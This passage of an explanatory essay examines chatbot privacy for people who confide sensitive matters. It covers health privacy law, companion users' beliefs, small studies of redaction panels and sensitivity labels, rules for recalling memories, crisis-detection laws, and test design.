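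There are good reasons to be cautious about creating a similar privilege for chatbots. The therapist's privilege exists to encourage people to speak, and people already confide in chatbots without one. Those who don't know that a court can obtain their chats won't be franker if the law changes. Therapists also have professional duties in return for their privilege, and can lose their licence if they neglect them. An AI company might use the privilege to withhold evidence of harm its product had caused. Lawmakers could avoid that by giving the privilege to users and their families, but they would still have to decide which conversations it covers. Rottenberg's log, for example, contained recipes and cover letters as well as suicidal thoughts. A privilege only limits what courts can demand, so it would not stop a company from using the same conversation for training or ads.

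### Why health privacy law often doesn't apply

Whether HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects medical information depends on who holds it. The law covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them, but usually not a general chatbot that people use on their own account. Many Americans assume that the law protects their medical information wherever it goes.

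HIPAA limits what the hospital can do with the man's answer of "12 drinks a week" on its form, but it normally doesn't apply when he tells a chatbot on his phone about a bottle of vodka a day, a far more sensitive disclosure. When a patient downloads her test results and pastes them into a chatbot, HIPAA no longer covers that copy. If the hospital provided the chatbot, the company behind it would usually have to follow HIPAA as a contractor. The man may therefore have more legal protection when he uses the hospital's formal-looking chatbot than when he uses the same AI on his phone, even if the phone feels more private.

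Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states, such as Washington, protect health data held by companies outside healthcare. In the European Union, the GDPR gives health data special protection whether a clinic or a chatbot company holds it.

### What companion users believe

Most of the users Chiu and Foote interviewed in early 2025 knew that a company ran their AI companion. They trusted the companion anyway, because they were thinking about other risks. One said there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". That is reasonable if the danger is gossip among friends, but it doesn't apply to a court or a data breach. Another user was more worried about the company than about the technology, and assumed that the company kept a copy of anything a user deleted.

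Others were trusting or resigned. One was confident that the provider would use the data wisely, while another thought their own data too unimportant to worry about. Several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too many. For someone attached to a companion, its long memory is part of what makes the relationship valuable, so a policy of quick deletion could seem like a threat.

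Most dealt with this tension by hiding their identity while still sharing their feelings. Four used fake names, one used a separate e-mail address, and several withheld photos or their full names. One thought she could safely share any text because nobody could trace it to her, but that a photo of her face could identify her. Hiding their identity gives users some protection if strangers see a leaked chat. It protects them less from the company, which may have their IP address, payment details or phone number, and not at all if someone finds the conversation on their phone.

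One study participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which they called "the very intelligent box that I put information into", than with an AI companion that felt like a person. But a company doesn't delete data sooner because its chatbot feels like a person. The study had only 15 participants, some recruited from a Replika forum, and it probably missed users who had left over privacy worries.

### Where the gap is widest

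Companion apps probably have the widest gap between felt and actual privacy, because users feel so much safer confiding in them, even if their data practices are no worse than ChatGPT's. Among general assistants, the gap is widest in ordinary Meta AI chats, where a friendly conversation can affect the ads someone sees on other apps and the user can't opt out. Incognito chats on a workplace account are less common but particularly misleading, because the label implies secrecy and the employer may be the person the user wants to hide them from.

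The gap has narrowed most in Meta's Incognito Chat, if the system works as Meta describes. Meta now offers both one of the least private assistants and perhaps the most private one, so users have to know which one they have open. Gemini's temporary chats are a more modest improvement, because Google still keeps them, though only for 72 hours. None of these modes protects a conversation that the user has saved, as Heppner had when the FBI searched his home.

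## Tests of designs that protect people who disclose

People would probably tell a chatbot fewer secrets if a privacy warning appeared above every message. Some would be safer, but others would get worse answers. If a heavy drinker leaves out how much he drinks, the chatbot may congratulate him on deciding to stop without warning him that sudden withdrawal can be dangerous. A user who doesn't mention her suicidal thoughts may not be given a crisis line number.

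Which facts people leave out therefore matters more than how many. A chatbot can answer the man safely only if he says how much he drinks, how long he has done so, and whether he has ever had a seizure. He also has to mention the school run, since he might drive drunk again. He can leave out the names of the school and his wife, which lowers the exposure stakes without making the answer worse. A good design would get people to drop the details that identify someone and keep the ones the answer depends on. Researchers have mostly measured only whether people hold things back.

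### Warnings and redaction before a message goes out

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a privacy panel that opened when the user pressed send. Before the message left the browser, the panel listed any names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers in it. The user could replace an item with a label or a fake value, or in some cases with a less specific version, such as only the year of a birth date. They could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

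Ten computer science students worked first without the panel and then, one to four days later, with it. They summarised e-mails, searched contracts and checked travel plans, using documents that contained personal details, and did not know the study was about privacy. Without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the settings for training or memory. With it, eight masked at least some details and five used at least one of the two settings. Four also began deleting information by hand before sending.

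Many of the students' choices were sensible. One student masked everything the panel listed before searching a housing contract for maintenance rules, because names and birth dates could not affect the answer. The same student kept rough addresses in a schedule so that the chatbot could work out travel times. Another took more care with their own details than with other people's, which they admitted "is not good".

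The researchers designed the panel to miss health and financial details, to see whether students would look for them. Only one student did, while four others noticed such details or realised there might be some, but did nothing. One student turned off training and memory and then stopped masking, trusting the company to keep its promise. Another planned to opt out of training but stayed in after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. Masking could also spoil a task, because the fake-name option gave everyone in an e-mail thread the same name.

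Everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. Some evidence suggests that the lesson lasted. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* reports surveys of the same students before the sessions and at least a week afterwards. Three of the ten could describe masking individual details before, and all ten could afterwards. But the number who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one, and students who know about a method may not use it.

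Before the study, two of the ten students also warned that people tell chatbots their private worries, but none gave this warning afterwards. The change may mean nothing in such a small group, but a panel that flags only names and numbers could lead people to think that privacy covers nothing else.

The main weakness of redaction for people who confide is that it misses sensitive messages that contain no identifiers. The man's message about the vodka contains no name, number or address, so the panel would not open. Masking would help if he named the school and a stranger later read the chat, but it would not protect him from a company that has his e-mail address. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe an earlier tool, Casper, that also warns users about sensitive topics. Such a warning might well work, given that a few phishing e-mails cancelled the effect of the cartoon devil, but it might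 also stop someone from mentioning suicidal thoughts. Masking identifiers has been tested on a small scale. Leaving health and suicide out of the warnings is a matter of judgment, and nobody seems to have checked how such warnings affect the answers.

### Labels on sensitive questions

Chatbot designers can mark questions that people should think twice about answering. Carmichael (2022), in *Two essays on user experience with chatbots*, tested such disclosure nudges, which are small cues meant to influence a choice without restricting it. Nineteen people created profiles on six invented websites by answering a chatbot's questions, and they could skip any question by typing a dash. On three of the sites, a label beside the chat classified each question as "general" or "sensitive".

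The "sensitive" label, which was supposed to make people careful, had no significant effect. Averaged over the sites, people answered 91.2 per cent of the sensitive questions with the label and 90.7 per cent without it. The more reassuring "general" label raised the share of harmless questions people answered from 97.4 to 99.3 per cent (p = 0.033). A company that wanted more data could therefore use only the "general" label.

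An eye tracker showed that people looked at the labels for about three seconds per question, so they hadn't missed them. But each combination of nudges appeared on only one website. The labelled sites were for a gym, a travel agency and dating, and the others were for careers, insurance and groceries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the sites. Seven of the 19 people answered every question, which made an effect from any cue harder to detect. The participants had signed consent forms in a university laboratory and may have felt safe there regardless of the labels.

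### Rules for bringing up a past confidence

Companion apps that remember what users tell them can bring up a confidence at a bad moment. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users about such moments. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another was role-playing a life-or-death scene when the character broke off to soothe a fear of thunder it had stored in memory. Users also complained when a companion ignored things they had deliberately told it.

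From the interviews, Guo and colleagues wrote a set of instructions called Reconsider. For each stored item, the model has to check five things:

- whether the item is still true and concerns the right person
- whether the user has allowed this use of it
- whether the reply would be worse without it
- whether there is a reason to use it now
- whether it supports the conclusion the model wants to draw

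The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks permission without revealing the secret. If the man asks for a restaurant, the model could leave out wine bars without explaining why. If he asks about paracetamol, it should mention his drinking, because heavy drinking raises the drug's risk of liver damage.

Guo and colleagues tested the rules on 80 invented scenarios. Five models answered each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief basic instructions, and two other AI models judged the pairs without knowing which was which. One judge preferred the Reconsider reply in 36.5 per cent of pairs and the basic reply in 21.3 per cent, while the other preferred them in 50.8 and 28.0 per cent. Much of this advantage may have come from Reconsider's general advice about good conversation. In a follow-up with two of the models, the full instructions led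 a version without the memory rules by only 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other.

No user rated any of these replies, and the judges gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs. The rules sometimes made a reply worse. In one scenario, a user was sleeping badly and frustrated by "that thing", and the chatbot had a record of two likely causes, a late project and a lease renewal. With the basic instructions, it offered both as possibilities. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain, which might well make someone who had already confided both problems feel forgotten.

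Forgetting a disclosure about suicide could be dangerous, so I would not let any of the five checks remove it when a later message suggests a crisis. This is my judgment, and the scenarios don't settle the question.

Reconsider also controls only how the chatbot uses a memory. The model still receives the whole history, and the company still stores it. Several of the interviewed users wanted to inspect, correct or delete what the app had stored, and one thought a week was long enough to keep a record of a passing mood. Storing memories for less time would probably reduce closeness only slightly, since memory added almost none in the two large trials that randomly assigned it.

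### A more formal tone

A formal tone or layout is the easiest measure to adopt, but the evidence that it makes people more careful is weak. Neither the page with the university crest nor Cox's formal chatbot clearly made people less willing to disclose.

Accuracy is a better reason for a sober tone, because models became less accurate when Ibrahim and colleagues trained them to be warm. Accuracy matters more than charm in answering the man's question about stopping tomorrow.

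A sober tone has a drawback, though, because people in Kirk's month-long trial felt better understood by the friendlier versions. A sudden change of tone could be worse than either style. Someone who has joked with a chatbot for an hour and then mentions self-harm may take a paragraph of official prose as a rebuke. None of the experiments on tone tested a mid-conversation switch. I would prefer a chatbot that stays kind while stating the facts plainly.

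### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Lawmakers like reminders because they are simple to require. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must show the notice at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Few people will see the three-hour notice, since even the participants in Fang's month-long trial spent only minutes a day with ChatGPT.

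The reminder may also be unnecessary for most users, since most of the companion users Chiu and Foote interviewed already knew they were talking to a company's software. Believing that no person is listening can make people less guarded, as it did with the virtual interviewer, so the reminder could encourage disclosure. Users also wouldn't learn from it that the company keeps a copy of what they disclose.

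Another objection to repeated reminders is that they could hurt isolated users. Someone who has no one else to talk to may know that the companion is a program and still take comfort in it. Reminding her just after she has written that nobody cares about her might make her feel more alone, or make her stop before the chatbot has offered any help. But a user who has begun to believe that the companion loves her may need the reminder. Both arguments are plausible. The experiments on labels measured disclosure and comfort among ordinary volunteers, so they can't show how repeated reminders affect lonely people. Until someone tests that, a notice at the start seems safer than a timed one that can interrupt a confession.

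### Detecting a crisis and reaching a person

New York also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to a service such as the 988 crisis line, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), published by LegiScan, has a similar rule. From July 2027, companies there must report each year how many referrals they issued, but that count won't measure how many users contacted the services.

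A referral may achieve little. In Sophie Rottenberg's log, ChatGPT recommended a therapist when she was already hiding her suicidal thoughts from one. A more useful reply might have asked what made it hard to tell the therapist and offered to help her write the first two sentences of that disclosure. This idea is sensible but still needs a trial.

California's newer statute, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, goes further for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), however, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It need not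 notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, which matters when the parent is the reason for the crisis.

Children with linked accounts must also know beforehand that a parent may hear about such conversations. This is fair to them, but it may stop some of the children the law is meant to help from disclosing. The closest evidence is mildly encouraging, since the students in Lee's three-week study kept disclosing after a mental health professional could see what they shared. But those students had volunteered for a study, and they were sharing with a professional rather than a parent.

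In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for AI services that imitate people. The draft would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A human takeover could save lives, but a service as large as ChatGPT would need a very large staff to provide it, and users would learn that a stranger might join their most private conversations. False alarms would add to the staff's work and bring strangers into more conversations.

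Crisis detection can also cause some conversations to be kept longer. Adam's Law requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years when it has notified a parent, or when it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves after conversations with its chatbot. There are good reasons for this, since a family may need the log as evidence, but it means that some of the most sensitive things a child types will be kept longer than everything else in the account.

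### The laws and their present status

| Law | Main duties that affect disclosure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Notices that the user isn't talking to a human; detection of suicidal talk and referral | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; crisis protocol; breaks and reminders for known minors | In force since January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 |
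| California's Adam's Law | For children, no lasting memory by default, time limits, crisis protocol and limits on flattery and claimed feelings | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1, 2027 |
| New York's S9051B | Ban on twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

*New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* (Nelson Mullins) gives the starting date of the first New York law, and *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the two California statutes fit together. The newer California statute removes the older one's special duties towards minors, including the reminder every three hours. Read literally, it seems to remove them in January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin.

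These laws reach well beyond apps marketed as companions. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it covers any system that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's S9051B exempts a customer service or technical assistant only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

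S9051B restricts features such as simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided earlier, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. Adam's Law has similar limits, and also bars companies from letting a chatbot encourage children to rely on it for emotional support or discourage them from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult.

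The evidence supports these rules' limits on flattery more strongly than their limits on memory. But the large memory trials studied adults, and a 13-year-old may respond differently to a companion that remembers her. Lawmakers had to act without good experiments on children, which would be hard to run ethically.

Age checks themselves reduce users' privacy. S9051B also applies to users whose age the company has not checked, so anyone who wants the full product must show that she is an adult. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer a method that doesn't need government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. California's proposed rules for web users allow companies to estimate age from a face, but do not accept a user's word alone. Someone who has just scanned her face may not feel anonymous when she starts to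 type, even if the company deletes the image immediately.

### Testing with the way people really confide

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion chatbot. A company that uses only public benchmarks will have to justify that choice. The statute doesn't specify how the test messages should sound, even though that could determine whether a chatbot passes.

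A formal test might include the question "What are the risks of stopping alcohol suddenly after prolonged heavy use?" A man at risk is more likely to spend ten messages on football and his bad back, mention in the middle that he drinks a bottle most nights, and finish with "might just quit tmrw, cant be that hard". The danger is explicit in the formal question, but in his conversation the chatbot has to connect a cheerful last message with a fact from several turns earlier.

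Three of the experiments on models suggest that a user's emotional state or earlier disclosures can change how a model replies. Sadness made Ibrahim's warm models less accurate, loneliness made the models in Li's study less critical, and earlier disclosures in *Beyond Small Talk* sometimes changed the reply to a later message. A test that starts each question in an empty chat would miss the effects of earlier messages.

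These experiments changed the user's mood or history, and not slang or spelling. To find out what causes a failure, testers could write each dangerous question in four versions:

1. a formal question in an empty chat
2. the same question in casual language
3. the casual question after a gradual personal conversation
4. the same conversation, with the crucial fact several turns before the last message

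Comparing neighbouring versions would show whether wording, history or distance from the crucial fact makes the difference, but doing this properly takes many conversations. If a model fails 2 per cent of the time with the formal question and 6 per cent with the gradual conversation, testers would need about 370 separate conversations of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With only 50 of each, the two could easily look equally safe.

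Tests of these designs should count unnecessary alarms as well as missed dangers, because a chatbot that treats every message after a disclosure as a symptom may discourage people from disclosing again. Simulated users can only partly replace real ones, since a language model playing a drinker may state its intake more clearly than a real drinker would.

### The same assistant in a clinic portal and a messaging app

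Suppose a hospital puts an assistant in its patient portal, and a company offers the same model in a messaging app. The man tells both that he wants to stop drinking tomorrow. Both should warn him that people who drink this heavily can have seizures when they stop, so he should speak to a clinician first. Most of what surrounds that medical advice should differ between the portal and the app.

In the portal, the hospital already knows who he is, so masking his name would achieve nothing. He needs to know which staff can read the chat and whether it goes into his record. Knowing this may make him more guarded, but a nurse who reads the chat can help him. The app doesn't need his identity. It can offer to mask his wife's name and the school before he sends them, and state in one line how long the company keeps the conversation. Health privacy law usually protects only the portal's copy.

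A user's drinking history is useful in his medical record, where he should be able to see and correct it. The app should ask before storing it, and should not bring it up when he wants a recipe. If he has ever mentioned suicide, that information should be available for use in a later emergency, both in the record and in the app.

| Choice | Clinic portal | Messaging app | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
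| Audience | Name the staff who can read the chat | State what the company keeps, and for how long | Judgment; people often can't infer this from the screen |
| Identifying details | Limit access within the hospital | Offer to mask them before sending | Masking tested with ten students, on documents rather than confessions |
| Memory | A record he can check and correct | Ask first, and keep it briefly | Rules for raising memories tested only with AI judges; storage periods are judgment |
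| Tone | Plain and formal | Relaxed, but plain about medical facts | Formal tone tested for perceived competence; accuracy tested on models |
| Machine notice | At the start | At the start, and not during a crisis where the law allows | Required in some places; effect on lonely users untested |
| Crisis | Alert staff on duty and show emergency numbers | Connect him to a crisis line and help him tell someone he trusts | Judgment; detection tested on prepared conversations |
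| Release tests | Formal and gradual conversations | The same set, with more casual ones | Effects of mood and history tested on models |

I would spend most of the portal's budget on the crisis route. A hospital's logo suggests that someone there is paying attention. If the man writes at three in the morning that his hands are shaking and he has started seeing things, he may wait for a nurse who won't open the message until nine. Before he starts typing, the portal should show whether anyone is on duty. If he reports those symptoms, it should immediately show the emergency number, whatever the hour.
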